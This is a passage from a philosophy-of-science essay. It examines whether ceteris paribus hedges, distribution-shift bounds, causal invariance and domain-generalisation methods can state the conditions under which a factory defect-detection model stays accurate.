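Attempts to complete the list usually start from the dilemma that the price law illustrated. A generalisation with exceptions is false if stated without a hedge, but adding the hedge seems to make it empty. For example, "All As are Bs unless something interferes" is true whatever the world is like if "interferes" covers anything that stops an A from being a B. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy treats this dilemma as the main challenge for any theory of ceteris paribus laws.

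The factory engineers face the same choice. "The model errs on 2% of parts" was true in the test month but became false when the washing crew changed the detergent. "The model errs on 2% of parts unless something makes the rate different" is true, but it would be just as true with 50% in place of 2%. For the claim to be neither false nor empty, the engineers have to describe what the clause excludes without mentioning the failure.

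### Strict laws and hedged applications

Earman and colleagues argue that the laws of fundamental physics need no ceteris paribus conditions, and that philosophers who think otherwise have confused laws with their applications. Newton's law of gravitation gives the force that two masses exert on each other, but not the paths they follow. To predict a path, a physicist writes an equation for the particular system and adds assumptions, such as that none of the bodies carries an electric charge. The philosopher Nancy Cartwright had argued that the law misdescribes charged bodies, since they don't move as gravity alone would make them move. Earman and colleagues reply that the assumption about charge is false in such cases, and that this assumption is not part of the law. They also deny that Kepler's rule about elliptical orbits is a law, because it follows from Newton's laws only if the universe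 contains just two bodies.

Earman and colleagues state the condition for applying Newton's theory to a planet in one sentence, without listing the other forces that might act on it. Those forces must be so small that, by the theory's own calculations, ignoring them leaves the prediction as accurate as the physicist wants. This condition covers forces that nobody has discovered, though the physicist still has to find out whether such a force is present.

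They don't extend this claim to psychology, economics or medicine. They accept that most generalisations in those fields have exceptions, and that nobody can rewrite them as finite statements that are both informative and exceptionless. But they deny that these generalisations are hedged laws, because they think a hedged law is impossible to test. Suppose the law is "other things being equal, all Fs are Gs", and a researcher finds an F. She can't infer that it is a G, or even that it is probably a G, since other things may be unequal and the law gives her no way to estimate how often they are. She could add the premise that other things are equal in this case, but unless she can check that premise, her test depends on something untestable. If she can check it, she can write whatever she checks into the law, which then becomes strict.

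They reject two common replies. The first is that a strong correlation between F and G in a large population confirms the hedged law. They answer that it confirms a precise statistical claim about that population, to which the hedged law adds nothing. The second is that researchers can confirm the law by finding a separate explanation for each exception. But although many white substances are safe to eat and chemists can explain why each of the others is harmful, nobody would conclude that white substances are safe to eat, ceteris paribus.

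Earman and colleagues suggest that an oncologist who says "smoking causes cancer, other things being equal" is abbreviating a body of precise findings, such as the higher rate of lung cancer among smokers and the effect of tobacco compounds on cells in the laboratory. The philosopher Clark Glymour objected that two oncologists who work with different data would then mean different things by the same sentence, although they seem to agree. The suggestion works better for the factory, where "the camera is 98% accurate, other things being equal" can abbreviate a test report that gives the month, the number of pictures and the number of errors. The report is precise, but it contains no prediction about the following month.

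### Completers

Jerry Fodor, a philosopher of mind, hoped to keep hedged laws by completing them with vocabulary from other sciences. Psychologists say that a person who wants something will try to do what they believe is the best way to get it. A stroke can prevent this. Psychology has no terms for the damaged tissue, but neurology does, so a neurologist might complete the law.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives his definition from 1991. Let the law be "ceteris paribus, As are Bs", and let R be a realiser of A, meaning a physical state that amounts to A on a particular occasion. For the psychological law, R would be a state of the person's brain. A factor C is a completer, relative to R and B, if

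- R and C together are strictly sufficient for B,
- R alone is not sufficient for B, and
- C alone is not sufficient for B.

The simplest proposal is that the hedged law is true if every realiser of A has a completer. Stephen Schiffer objected that one mental state can have very different physical realisers, which are unlikely to all have completers. Fodor therefore allowed a realiser to lack a completer for one law, provided that it has completers for many other laws about A. Mott's counterexample was the law "ceteris paribus, a thirsty person will eat salt". The brain states that realise thirst probably have no completers for eating salt, but they have completers for many other laws about thirst, so Fodor's definition wrongly makes the salt law true. Requiring enough realisers to have completers for the law in question removes this counterexample.

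Pietroski and Rey compared the ceteris paribus clause to a cheque. Someone who asserts a hedged law promises to explain each exception when it turns up, without listing the exceptions in advance. On their 1995 account, a law of the form "other things being equal, As are Bs" is true and has content if three conditions hold. First, "A" and "B" must be terms of the kind that laws use. Second, if an A is not a B, that must be because of some factor that investigators can confirm independently. Third, the law must itself explain something.

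That promise is too easy to keep, as Earman and Roberts show with the example "ceteris paribus, all spherical bodies conduct electricity". A rubber ball doesn't conduct, but its molecular structure explains why, and there is independent evidence for that structure. Schurz proved that for a law of the form "ceteris paribus, all As are Bs", Pietroski and Rey's definition requires little more than that each A has a deterministic, independently identifiable cause of its being a B or not. This requirement is too weak, because it doesn't connect being spherical with conducting electricity, and too strong, because it rules out ceteris paribus laws about random processes. Schurz also showed that accounts of this kind make "if a person looks to the right, she will see a kangaroo" a true ceteris paribus law.

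A promise about a learned model would have the same weakness. Suppose the factory replaces its model with a program that labels every part "sound". Whenever the program misses a defective part, an inspector can find the scratch under a magnifying glass, so every exception has an independent explanation, but the program is still useless. Engineers need a condition they can apply before the part reaches the camera.

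### Nuts, cigarettes and regression models

Kowalenko (2011), in *The epistemology of hedged laws*, argues that scientists often do have such a condition, because their statistical model supplies it. His main example is research on nuts. One large study found that women who ate nuts almost daily had a 34% lower risk of coronary heart disease than women who rarely or never ate them. But women who eat nuts may also smoke less or weigh less. To separate these influences, researchers use multivariate regression, which in its basic form fits the equation

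Y = b₀ + b₁X₁ + b₂X₂ + … + bₚXₚ + e.

Here Y is the outcome, X₁ is the amount of nuts a woman eats, and the other Xs are factors such as age, body mass index, smoking and high blood pressure. The term e is whatever the equation leaves unexplained. The researchers choose the numbers b₀ to bₚ that minimize the sum of the squared differences between predicted and observed outcomes. The number b₁ is the expected change in Y when X₁ rises by one unit and the other Xs stay the same. The researchers hold the women's weight constant in the arithmetic, without anyone having kept it constant in fact.

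According to Kowalenko, "ceteris paribus, nuts lower women's risk by 34%" means that nuts lower the risk by that much as long as the variables in the model stay the same or within a set range. The model gives the clause "fully determinate content". If researchers later add a variable, the clause changes but is just as precise. They can test the claim by comparing groups that are alike in the listed variables but differ in how many nuts they eat. Kangaroo laws don't qualify, because no serious model of any data supports them.

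Earman and colleagues could accept most of this. They already say that a clause is harmless if it abbreviates a known list, and they would agree that the claim about nuts is testable in this form. But Kowalenko's own example suggests that the clause has to cover more than the variables in the model. Nuts can kill people with a severe allergy, and allergy is not among the variables. He explains that food scientists typically remove such cases before fitting the model because they already know about allergies. A reader who took the clause from the equation alone would miss this condition.

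In a later paper, *Ceteris Paribus-Laws: A Naturalistic Account*, Kowalenko gives the clause two parts. The explicit part lists the factors the model controls for, and the implicit part is the claim that, as far as the evidence shows, everything else is irrelevant. He illustrates this with three studies of babies whose mothers smoked during pregnancy. Each study measured the time a baby takes to reach peak airflow when breathing out, as a fraction of the whole breath. A low fraction generally indicates poorer lung function. In Australia, Stick and Burton started with 13 possible influences, including the baby's weight and a family history of asthma, and kept five for their main model. The average fraction was 0.049 lower in babies whose mothers smoked more than ten cigarettes a day. A Norwegian study, which also counted passive smoking, found a drop of 0.04 and controlled for a different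 set of factors, including family income. A British study of premature babies found a drop of 0.057 and controlled for fewer factors.

The US Surgeon General concluded from these studies that smoking during pregnancy reduces lung function in infants. Kowalenko admits that he can't say what the clause for that general conclusion contains. A merged list of the conditions from every study would be enormously complex and would probably require some factor to be both present and absent.

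The implicit part is harder to reconcile with the claim that the content is determinate, because it concerns an unlimited number of factors, and Kowalenko accepts that finite evidence could never specify them all. The Surgeon General's report acknowledges that standard analyses "implicitly assume an absence of confounding from all unmeasured factors". Kowalenko replies that rejecting a law for this reason would be a perfectionist fallacy, since scientists revise their models in light of new evidence. That is a fair defence of the studies, but it helps the factory engineers less. A regression on ten factors at least names them, while the camera's model takes in thousands of brightness values, none of which represents the detergent.

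### One sentence for every case

Learning theorists don't need a list, because the same-distribution assumption covers every case in one sentence. The distribution includes the right answers as well as the pictures, so the assumption covers all twelve conditions in the factory table, including the two that the sentence about light left out. It also rules out burrs from a new cutting tool. The assumption isn't trivial, because it doesn't refer to the model's errors and can be false while the model still works perfectly.

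Once an engineer accepts the assumption, the test-set guarantee follows by proof. The theorem has no exceptions, and the only uncertainty is whether this factory satisfies the assumption this month. Earman and colleagues describe much the same situation in physics.

Taken literally, it probably doesn't. Lamps dim a little every day, and no two deliveries of coating are identical. Cartwright complained that physical laws may be true with their hedges attached but then cover only the few cases where conditions are right, and the same complaint applies here. Statisticians have a weaker version that requires the two distributions to be close instead of identical. The total variation distance between distributions P and Q is the largest difference between the probabilities that they give to the same set of cases:

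TV(P, Q) = sup over all sets A of | P(A) − Q(A) |.

It is 0 when the distributions are identical and 1 when they have no cases in common. Now let P be the test distribution, Q the deployment distribution, and A the set of cases that the model gets wrong. Then P(A) is the model's true error in testing and Q(A) its true error in deployment. By definition they can't differ by more than the distance, so

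deployment error ≤ test error + TV(P, Q).

The same bound holds for the average of any loss between 0 and 1. If the test error is 2% and the distance is 0.10, the deployment error can be as high as 12%, which happens when a tenth of the probability moves from pictures the model gets right to pictures it gets wrong. The ceiling in the earlier example was 11.8% because only nine-tenths of the pictures still arrived under the old conditions, so the old errors contributed 1.8% instead of 2%. The sampling margin raises the ceiling further. If 2% is only the error measured on 10,000 pictures, the true test error may be 3.4%, and the ceiling is then about 13.4%.

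No change, whether or not anyone has thought of it, can raise the error by more than the distance. This states the conditions completely and allows for small differences. But engineers need a value for the distance, and they have no good way to get one for images.

Suppose a camera can produce only a trillion different pictures, far fewer than a real camera can, and all are equally likely. In one factory, the training and deployment pictures both come from the whole trillion, so the distance is 0. In another, the training pictures come from a randomly chosen half of the trillion and the deployment pictures from the other half, so the distance is 1. An engineer collects 10,000 pictures of each kind. In either factory, the chance that any picture occurs twice is only about one in 5,000, so she will almost certainly have 20,000 different pictures and no way to tell which factory she is in. She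 can make progress by assuming that similar pictures have similar probabilities, but that is another assumption.

A minimum value for the distance is easier to find. Suppose the engineer has a second program that guesses whether each picture in an even mixture came from training or deployment. The best possible program would be right with probability (1 + TV)/2, so if the engineer's program is right 55% of the time in the long run, the distance must be at least 0.10. The guarantee needs a maximum, however, and this test doesn't provide one. Even if the program does no better than chance, the distance may be large, because a better program might succeed.

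Each case also includes a label, so the distance can change even when the pictures don't. If the customer starts to reject hairline scratches, and 5% of parts have them, the distance between the old and new distributions is 0.05. Measuring that distance requires labels for the new parts. A harmless change can also make the distance large. If a software update prints the date in the corner of every picture, no new picture is identical to an old one, and the distance is 1. The bound then allows an error of 100%, even if that corner doesn't affect the model's output.

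### What the impossibility theorems prove

The no-free-lunch theorems, which Fauriat uses to support his argument about frames, show that no learning method can do without assumptions. Sterkenburg and Grünwald (2021), in *The no-free-lunch theorems of supervised learning*, explain them with an example about oatmeal. On each of three mornings, a learner predicts whether the oatmeal will be tasty, knowing only how it tasted on earlier mornings. There are eight possible histories. Before a meal, the learner might have any of seven records, from an empty one to two mornings' results. A learning method assigns a prediction to each record, so there are 2⁷ = 128 possible methods.

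Each of these methods makes no mistakes in one history, one mistake in three histories, two mistakes in three, and three mistakes in one. Its average error rate over the eight histories is therefore one half. This is true both of a method that expects the next bowl to be like the previous ones and of one that expects the opposite. David Wolpert, who proved some of the first such theorems in the 1990s, concluded that all learning algorithms are equivalent.

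Sterkenburg and Grünwald reject that conclusion. The average treats all eight histories as equally likely, which is already an assumption about the world. It makes each morning's oatmeal like the toss of a fair coin, so earlier mornings carry no information about the next. They point out that this amounts to assuming that learning is impossible. The theorems do show that no method that takes in only data can succeed in every situation. Any such method must favour some patterns over others before it sees the data, a preference researchers call its inductive bias.

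Many standard methods take as input both the data and a hypothesis class, which is the set of rules the method may choose from. For example, empirical risk minimisation picks the rule in the class that makes the fewest errors on the training set. If the class isn't too rich and the same-distribution assumption holds, then with enough data the chosen rule will probably be almost as good as the best rule in the class, though even that rule may be bad. According to *Statistical learning theory and Occam's razor* (2023), the method has a justification relative to the class, but no class has an absolute justification.

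The theorems therefore prove that engineers need an assumption, but they don't rule out writing it down. Engineers write one down when they give a program a hypothesis class. For a large neural network, stating the class is less informative than it sounds, because the network's answers also depend, as Scorzato noted, on its design and training procedure. Engineers can write out that procedure in full and still not know how the network will label a part with a film of detergent on it.

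The no-free-lunch theorems apply even when the distribution never changes. Ben-David, Lu, Luu and Pál proved separate results for a changed distribution in *Impossibility Theorems for Domain Adaptation* (2010). Domain adaptation is learning from labelled examples of an old setting and unlabelled examples of a new one. Suppose the factory has labelled pictures of small parts and unlabelled pictures of large ones, and every large part has a dark ring that no small part has. The rings may be cracks, in which case all the large parts are defective, or harmless tool marks, in which case all are sound. The engineers' data are the same in both cases, so any method will produce the same model. Its answer for any large part is wrong in one of the two cases, so in at least one case its error on large parts is 50% or more.

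Covariate shift describes both cases, since a given picture has the same right answer in training and deployment. Ben-David and colleagues considered two further assumptions: that the inputs from the two settings are similar, as measured by the rules in the hypothesis class, and that some rule in the class does well in both settings. They proved that covariate shift plus only one of these doesn't guarantee success. This result also concerns how much engineers must assume. All three assumptions can be stated in short sentences, and the theorems don't suggest that a sufficient set would be impossible to write.

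### A complete statement that is no use as a checklist

Suppose an engineer asks the factory supervisor to check every Monday that the parts and their right answers still come from the same probability distribution as in the test month. The supervisor would not know what to inspect, whereas a physicist who reads that no external stresses may act on a metal bar knows what kind of thing to measure. The same-distribution condition rules out the new detergent, but it gives nobody a reason to ask the washing crew what they have bought. It also rules out the harmless date in the corner of the picture as strictly as the harmful film. The table of twelve conditions is incomplete, but each row gives the supervisor something to inspect.

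The learning theorists have therefore answered two of the three claims about enumeration. A short sentence can cover an endless list of conditions, and probability theory has the terms to express it. They have not answered the third claim, about ignorance, because an engineer can accept the sentence without knowing which events in the factory would make it false.

It is also hard to justify believing the sentence, for the reason Spelda and Stritecky give. People have to infer that a new setting resembles the test setting, and learning theory can't justify that inference without circularity. A record of past installations doesn't remove the problem. Suppose a company has installed these cameras in twenty factories, and conditions stayed the same in eighteen. To expect a 90% chance of success in the next factory, the company has to assume that it is like the other twenty, which is an assumption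 of the same kind. Spelda and Stritecky add that a weaker premise, exchangeability, the assumption that the order of the cases makes no difference, is also inductive and doesn't remove the circularity.

Their solution is to stop claiming that a method is reliable and claim only that it is the best available. They adopt a procedure from Schurz that combines the predictions of m candidate methods, with weights that grow exponentially with each method's past successes. After n rounds, the procedure's success rate is below that of the best candidate by at most

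1.78 × √( ln m / n ).

With ten candidates, the shortfall is at most 27 percentage points after 100 rounds and 2.7 points after 10,000, however the distribution changes. But the shortfall is measured only against the candidates, so if the detergent makes all ten models fail, the combination will fail too. The procedure also requires the right answer after each round, which a deployed camera normally doesn't receive.

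A defender of the view can answer that a premise may be fully stated even if nobody can prove it. Sterkenburg and Grünwald also draw on philosophers who deny that induction needs a general principle that the world is uniform, and who look for local reasons in each case. The engineers might know, for instance, that the supplier has a contract for the same coating and that the lamp is rated for five years. Spelda and Stritecky could respond that contracts and ratings also rest on past experience, but so does a physicist's belief that no unknown force is acting on a planet, so this isn't a special weakness of learned models.

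Kim and Kang (2026) make a narrower charge of circularity in *Machine Learning Beyond Statistical Consistency for Hybrid AI*. It concerns PAC ("probably approximately correct") learning, the standard framework for proving that a learned rule will probably have a small error. They argue that the same-distribution assumption makes such a proof circular when the thing to be learned is itself a true probability. Suppose a program forecasts a 30% chance that the next part will be defective, and the part is sound. This doesn't show whether the forecast was right, because the part could also have been sound if the true chance were 10% or 60%. To count its errors, the program would have to group together the occasions on which the true chance was the same, which requires already knowing the chances. Under the same-distribution assumption, the chance is the same on every occasion, so the program can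 group them all. The proof therefore starts from a claim about the probability that the program was supposed to learn.

Kim and Kang accept that the derivation is valid and that PAC learning is very useful in practice. Their theorem doesn't apply directly to the camera, which must produce a label, not a probability. Inspectors can check the label of each test part and count the errors without knowing any true chances. But the inference from those parts to later ones still depends on the assumption, and Kim and Kang are right that no finite record implies it.

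Kim and Kang describe one case in which a machine can learn a true probability without such an assumption. The machine has a record of every sentence people have used up to a certain time, and it calculates the probability of a given sentence from that record. They say that their result does not cover a sentence that isn't in the record. The factory camera, by contrast, has to label parts that nobody has made yet.

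## The view that causes settle which conditions matter

Some philosophers hold that the mechanism behind a regularity determines when the regularity holds, even if nobody can list the cases. The same-distribution condition, by contrast, doesn't mention causes. A new detergent can make the camera's results wrong because its film changes the light that comes off a part. No such causal chain leads from the factory canteen to the camera, so a new menu there can't affect the results.

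### Hedges that refer to an unknown mechanism

Strevens uses this idea to explain what "ceteris paribus" means. Printing money tends to cause inflation, but not if people hoard the new notes in mattresses. In general, a mechanism can fail because a condition it needs is missing, because something outside interferes with it, or because another process undoes its effect. An economist can't describe all these cases, but Strevens argues that she can still refer to them. She has a particular mechanism in mind, the target mechanism, even if she knows little about how it works. "Ceteris paribus, Fs are G" then means:

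When conditions O hold, F brings about G by way of the target mechanism M.

O is the smallest set of conditions that guarantees that M operates and that nothing interferes with it or reverses its effect. What belongs in O depends on M, not on how much the economist knows about it. Scientists may therefore not know the full content of their own claims. Strevens calls such content opaque.

Strevens gives an imaginary example. Biologists testing the hypothesis "ceteris paribus, ravens are black" find grey ravens that otherwise seem ordinary, and they reject the hypothesis. Decades later they learn that an industrial pollutant had blocked the development of black plumage. Strevens expects them to decide that the grey ravens never counted against the hypothesis, because it was about the birds' natural mechanism of coloration. On this view, the hypothesis excluded the pollutant from the start,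 although nobody could have said so at the time.

Astronomers have made similar revisions. Henrietta Leavitt discovered that the brightness of certain variable stars, now called Cepheids, is related to their period of variation. Nobody then knew why these stars vary, so her claim concerned whatever mechanism made the stars she had studied vary. According to Strevens, astronomers have several times found that a star which didn't fit such a relation varied through a different mechanism. They treated it as a new kind of star and kept the relation.

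Strevens also answers the charge that a hedged law is empty, using an example of a hypothesis that was false even with its hedge. After the Second World War, many economists believed that higher inflation goes with lower unemployment. Then both rose together. A mechanism that links them as the economists believed does exist, but it requires people's expectations of inflation to stay constant. Strevens argues that a ceteris paribus clause excluding changes in expectations would not make the hypothesis true, because the economists were describing the mechanisms that actually drove Western economies, and those allowed expectations to change.

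His account improves on Pietroski and Rey's promise to explain each exception, because the target mechanism limits what counts as an excuse. Like Earman and colleagues, he thinks a short sentence can exclude endlessly many disturbances. But his account only partly answers their complaint that hedged laws are hard to test. When the biologists found the grey ravens, they had no way to tell that the birds fell outside the hypothesis. Likewise, a hedge on the camera's accuracy could have excluded the new detergent from the first day, and nobody would have been warned.

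### Relations that survive an intervention

The philosopher James Woodward doubts that information nobody has can make an explanation good. In *There is No Such Thing as a Ceteris Paribus Law* (Woodward, 2002), he argues that generalisations in fields such as biology and economics are not ceteris paribus laws. His alternative, set out earlier in *Explanation and Invariance in the Special Sciences* (Woodward, 2000), is that a generalisation can explain something if it is invariant, meaning that it would continue to hold under at least some interventions on the variables it relates.

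An intervention on X is a change to X that can affect Y only through X and is uncorrelated with Y's other causes. For example, a falling barometer usually precedes a storm, because low air pressure causes both. If someone held the dial at randomly chosen readings, storms would no longer follow low readings. The relation between barometer and storm would hold under many other changes, such as a shift in the position of Mars, but it doesn't hold under an intervention on the barometer.

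Invariance comes in degrees. Woodward borrows an example from the economist Trygve Haavelmo, who imagined testing a car's speed on a flat, dry road. The tests would give an accurate relation between gas pedal position and top speed, which a driver could use, but a hill, a headwind or a different fuel would break it. The laws of thermodynamics hold under all those changes, so they support deeper explanations of how the car works. Woodward's criterion also excludes relations that merely have a completer. Some set of conditions guarantees that a person with a normal brain will speak English with a southern US accent, but it is not a law that all people with normal brains speak that way.

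Even a narrow relation can be useful. Woodward discusses a study of the *Union Leader*, a conservative New Hampshire newspaper, between 1960 and 1972. A change from below-average to above-average coverage went with a 22% increase in the vote for the paper's candidate. Woodward accepts that the coverage may have influenced those voters, but he wouldn't expect the same figure in Orange County, California, where many conservative voters disliked the liberal *Los Angeles Times*.

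On this view, the factory engineers need only be able to recognise that they are inside the camera's domain of invariance, without knowing its exact boundaries. Woodward says that people who use such explanations can typically do this. A driver can see the hill, for example, but the engineers had no comparable sign when the washing crew changed the detergent.

### Facts that license an induction

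Norton (2019) argues in *The Material Theory of Induction, Briefly* that inference from past cases to new ones also depends on how the world works. He holds that facts about the subject matter, rather than any universal rule, make an induction good, and that these facts hold only within some domain. For example, inferring that future winters will be snowy because past ones were is reasonable where the climate is stable, but not where it is warming.

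Norton's main example is Marie Curie's work on radium. She had only a few tenths of a gram of radium chloride at first, yet she stated without qualification that its crystals look exactly like those of barium chloride, and other scientists accepted this. The same pattern of reasoning would lead from "some samples of radium chloride are in Paris" to "all samples are in Paris". Chemistry supports only the first inference, because a substance generally has a characteristic crystal form but not a characteristic location.

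For Norton, an inference is good if the fact that licenses it holds, whether or not the person drawing the inference knows that it does. Strevens holds a similar view, and both views face the same practical difficulty: people can be wrong about the fact they rely on. In 2011 the OPERA collaboration reported neutrinos that travelled faster than light, partly because of a loose cable. The physicists' inference depended on a sound connection, which they did not have. In the camera example, facts about metal and light explain why scratches show up as bright lines from one picture to the next. No such facts support relying on a mark that happened to accompany defects in the training pictures.

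### One camera at two plants

Statisticians have turned the idea of invariance into a method for choosing features. Peters, Bühlmann and Meinshausen (2015), in *Causal inference using invariant prediction*, start with data from several environments, such as different factories or experiments. They look for a set of features S such that P(Y | X_S), the probability of each answer given those features, is the same in every environment. In their general form, for every environment e,

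Yᵉ = g(X_Sᵉ, εᵉ),

where ε is random noise that is independent of X_S. The function g and the distribution of the noise must be the same everywhere, but the features themselves may have any distribution.

Suppose the company runs the camera at two plants. A scratch usually shows up as a bright line, and a flickering lamp leaves dark bands across the picture. At plant A, inspectors photograph most defective parts, and a few good ones, on a bench with an old, flickering lamp. At plant B, old, flickering lamps hang over one belt in ten, and good and defective parts pass under them in their usual proportions. Each plant supplies 10,000 labelled pictures.

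| Pictures | Plant A | Plant B |
|---|---|---|
| With a bright line | 1,000, of which 900 show defective parts | 2,000, of which 1,800 show defective parts |
| Without a line | 9,000, of which 90 show defective parts | 8,000, of which 80 show defective parts |
| With dark bands | 1,000, of which 900 show defective parts | 1,000, of which 188 show defective parts |
| Without bands | 9,000, of which 90 show defective parts | 9,000, of which 1,692 show defective parts |

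At plant A, a rule that rejects every part with a line misclassifies 190 pictures, or 1.9%. A rule that rejects every part with bands also misclassifies 190. At plant B, the line rule misclassifies 2.8% of pictures and the band rule 25%.

Of the four possible sets of features, only lines alone pass the test of invariance. At both plants, a part with a line is defective 90% of the time and a part without one 1% of the time. The empty set fails because the probability of a defect with no features is 9.9% at plant A and 18.8% at plant B. Bands alone fail because a part with bands is defective 90% of the time at plant A but 18.8% of the time at plant B. Lines and bands together also fail. If the inspectors at plant A choose the bench only by whether a part is defective, a part with a line but no bands is defective about 45% of the time there, but 90% of the time at plant B.

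Ordinary training on plant A's pictures would favour the wrong rule. A rule that rejects only parts with both signs misclassifies about 1.7% of pictures at plant A, 0.2 percentage points less than the line rule, but 17.2% at plant B, 14.4 points more than the line rule.

Peters and colleagues keep only the features that appear in every set that passes. They prove that, under their assumptions, these features are all causes with a high probability chosen in advance. The method is cautious, so if both sets of pictures came from plant A in similar weeks, every set of features would pass, including the empty one, and the method would report no causes.

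They also applied the method to experiments in which biologists had disabled genes. The activity of one gene, YMR321C, varied much more in those experiments than in ordinary observation. Among cases where a second gene, YPL273W, was equally active, the difference was no longer statistically significant, so the second gene passed the method's test, at least approximately.

Invariance across training environments doesn't guarantee invariance elsewhere. If plant B had also photographed its defective parts under a flickering lamp, lines and bands together would have passed as well. Peters and colleagues would still report only lines, but an engineer who picked the most accurate set that passed would choose both. At a third plant with steady lamps, that engineer's rule would miss every defective part.

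The proof linking invariance to causes also has its own conditions. If S contains all the direct causes of Y, the relation holds under any intervention on the other variables, but it may fail if S leaves out a direct cause. The proof requires that nobody intervene on Y itself. A customer who starts rejecting hairline scratches is intervening on Y, so the customer's tolerance stays on the engineers' list. A bright line in a picture is only a trace of the scratch that causes the defect, and a streak of oil on the lens can leave the same trace.

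### Moving a result to another plant

Invariant prediction is used to find relations that stay the same. The computer scientists Judea Pearl and Elias Bareinboim developed a theory of transportability for relations that change in a known way. An engineer draws a diagram with an arrow from each cause to its effect and marks every variable whose mechanism may differ between the place where an experiment was run and the new place. She can then use the theory to determine whether the experiment's results, combined with observations from the new place, are enough to calculate what the experiment would show there.

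Suppose plant A slows its belt as an experiment and finds that the model then errs on 1% of small parts and 4% of large ones. There, 80% of parts are small, so the overall error is 1.6%. At plant B only 30% are small. If the mix of sizes is the only relevant difference, the engineer can use the formula

P*(y | do(x)) = Σ P(y | do(x), z) · P*(z).

The sum runs over the sizes z, the asterisk stands for plant B, and do(x) means that someone sets the belt speed instead of observing it. Without repeating the experiment, we can predict that the error at plant B is 0.3 × 1% + 0.7 × 4% = 3.1%.

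The correct formula depends on the diagram. If the plants differed in how easily pictures blur, the engineer would need to use plant B's rate of blurred pictures with a slow belt as the weight. She couldn't use the current rate, because slowing the belt changes it. She also assumes that every variable she leaves unmarked has the same mechanism at both plants. If plant B's inspectors apply a stricter standard and she hasn't marked that difference, the 3.1% is wrong.

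### Conditions that depend on the model

All these methods work with variables that somebody has named, such as lines, bands or belt speed. The camera's model receives thousands of brightness values and forms its own features from them. Its ceteris paribus conditions therefore depend on which features it uses, as well as on what causes defects. The lens has to stay clean if the model uses the lines, and the inspectors have to keep taking defective parts to the bench with the old lamp if it uses the bands.

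The bands are a shortcut, and Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues (2020), in *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks*, argue that many of deep learning's failures are symptoms of this one problem. Drawing on related findings in comparative psychology, education and linguistics, they suggest that shortcuts may be common to learning systems in general, including animals and people. Dolatabadi, Erfani and Leckie (2024), in *Be Persistent*, see signs of shortcut learning in models' trouble with new settings, their bias towards majority groups and their vulnerability to inputs altered to cause errors. They hope that mathematical methods for studying the shape of data will lead to a general way of detecting shortcuts, but so far they offer only a roadmap.

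Networks tend to learn the easiest features that are enough to classify the training examples correctly. *One-Pixel Shortcut* (2022) reviews evidence that a network may rely on an image's background or texture, and so label the same object differently in different surroundings. Some researchers have altered training images with noise designed to mislead the network, and models trained on these images do very badly on ordinary ones. One explanation is that the noise gives the network an easy texture to learn instead of the object. If so, this is stronger evidence than a correlation found after a failure, because the researchers intervened on the training data.

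Shortcuts make it harder to apply Strevens's account to a learned model. When the inspectors replace the old lamp, nothing interferes with the model's calculations. It still checks for bands but detects none. The engineers meant their claim about its accuracy to describe a mechanism that runs from scratches to labels, but the model never used one. Adding a hedge can't make the claim true, just as it couldn't for the economists' claim about inflation. A claim about a model that uses lines for some parts and bands for others resembles another of Strevens's examples, a claim about diabetes by researchers who don't know that the disease has two types. Each type has its own mechanism and conditions, so the hedge doesn't refer to a single set of conditions.

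The engineers can't tell which features a model uses from their knowledge of the factory or from the model's test score. At plant A, the line rule and the band rule both err on 1.9% of parts, and more pictures taken in the same way wouldn't separate them. Under a steady lamp, the line rule would still err on 1.9% of parts, while the band rule would miss every defective part and err on 9.9% overall.

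D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020) named this problem in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*. A training procedure is underspecified if it can produce many models that do equally well on held-out test data but behave differently elsewhere. The researchers trained groups of models on the same data with the same procedure, changing only details such as the random numbers used to start the training. The models had nearly the same test scores but different results on stress tests, which deliberately change a chosen condition. They found this pattern in several fields, including image recognition and medical imaging. Scorzato's point that two networks can agree on every test picture and disagree on a new one is therefore a practical concern.

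If the factory retrains its camera on the same pictures with a different random start, the new model may have the same score but depend on a different list of conditions. Unlike the researchers in Woodward's example, who study newspapers and voters, the engineers can intervene on the model directly. They can run the same picture with and without bands and compare the answers, but they first have to suspect that the bands matter.

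### Invariance methods against ordinary training

Researchers have tried to build the search for invariance into training, so that nobody has to name the features. Invariant risk minimisation (IRM) looks for features from which the same final rule gives the best predictions in every training environment. It is one of many methods for domain generalisation, which means training on several known environments to do well in an unknown one. Researchers usually test these methods by leaving out one environment at a time. *Domain Generalisation via Risk Distribution Matching* (2023) describes training a model on all the other environments and then testing it on the one left out.

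Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz (*In Search of Lost Domain Generalization*, 2020) found that earlier comparisons had used different datasets, networks and ways of choosing the final model. They built a common test, DomainBed, with seven datasets, nine algorithms and three ways of choosing the model. Ordinary training, which minimises errors on the pooled examples regardless of which environment each came from, matched the state of the art across all seven datasets when they implemented it carefully.

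They also argued that a domain generalisation method is incomplete unless it specifies how to choose the final model. Every method has settings that engineers must adjust. If they do this with pictures from the new plant, that plant is no longer unknown. If they use only pictures from the old plants, they may select a model that relies on the old lamps.

*Direct-Effect Risk Minimization for Domain Generalization* (2022) reports a later experiment in which IRM and other existing methods failed badly on handwritten digits that researchers had coloured. Colour usually indicates the right answer in two environments and the wrong one in the third. In the third, ordinary training scored 21.1%, IRM 21.5%, and twelve other existing methods between 20.3% and 27.6%. A coin toss would score 50%, so the models had evidently learned to follow the colour. The paper's own method reached 59.9%, but its inventors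 ran that comparison themselves. The inventors of risk distribution matching likewise report that it beat one established method by 10.1% on one large dataset and by 2.8% on another, though they acknowledge weaker results elsewhere.

Li, Gouk and Hospedales (2022), in *Finding lost DG*, proposed an explanation for the uneven record. They derived a bound on error in unknown environments that depends on the model's complexity, roughly its capacity to fit arbitrary labels. They conjectured that existing methods succeed or fail largely according to how they balance training error against complexity. If so, a method may help without having found any causes. They recommended ordinary training with a limit on complexity, set by leaving out one training environment at a time. Their own results on DomainBed supported this.

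These comparisons are evidence against the hope that adding an invariance criterion to training can replace causal knowledge. If all the known plants photograph defective parts under the same flickering lamp, comparing the plants won't reveal that a model relies on the lighting. The comparisons date from 2020 to 2023, so they don't settle how the much larger models of later years would perform. They also don't refute the theorem of Peters and colleagues, which applies to named variables and doesn't guarantee that a network will find the right features among thousands of brightness values.

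### The cause that nobody drew

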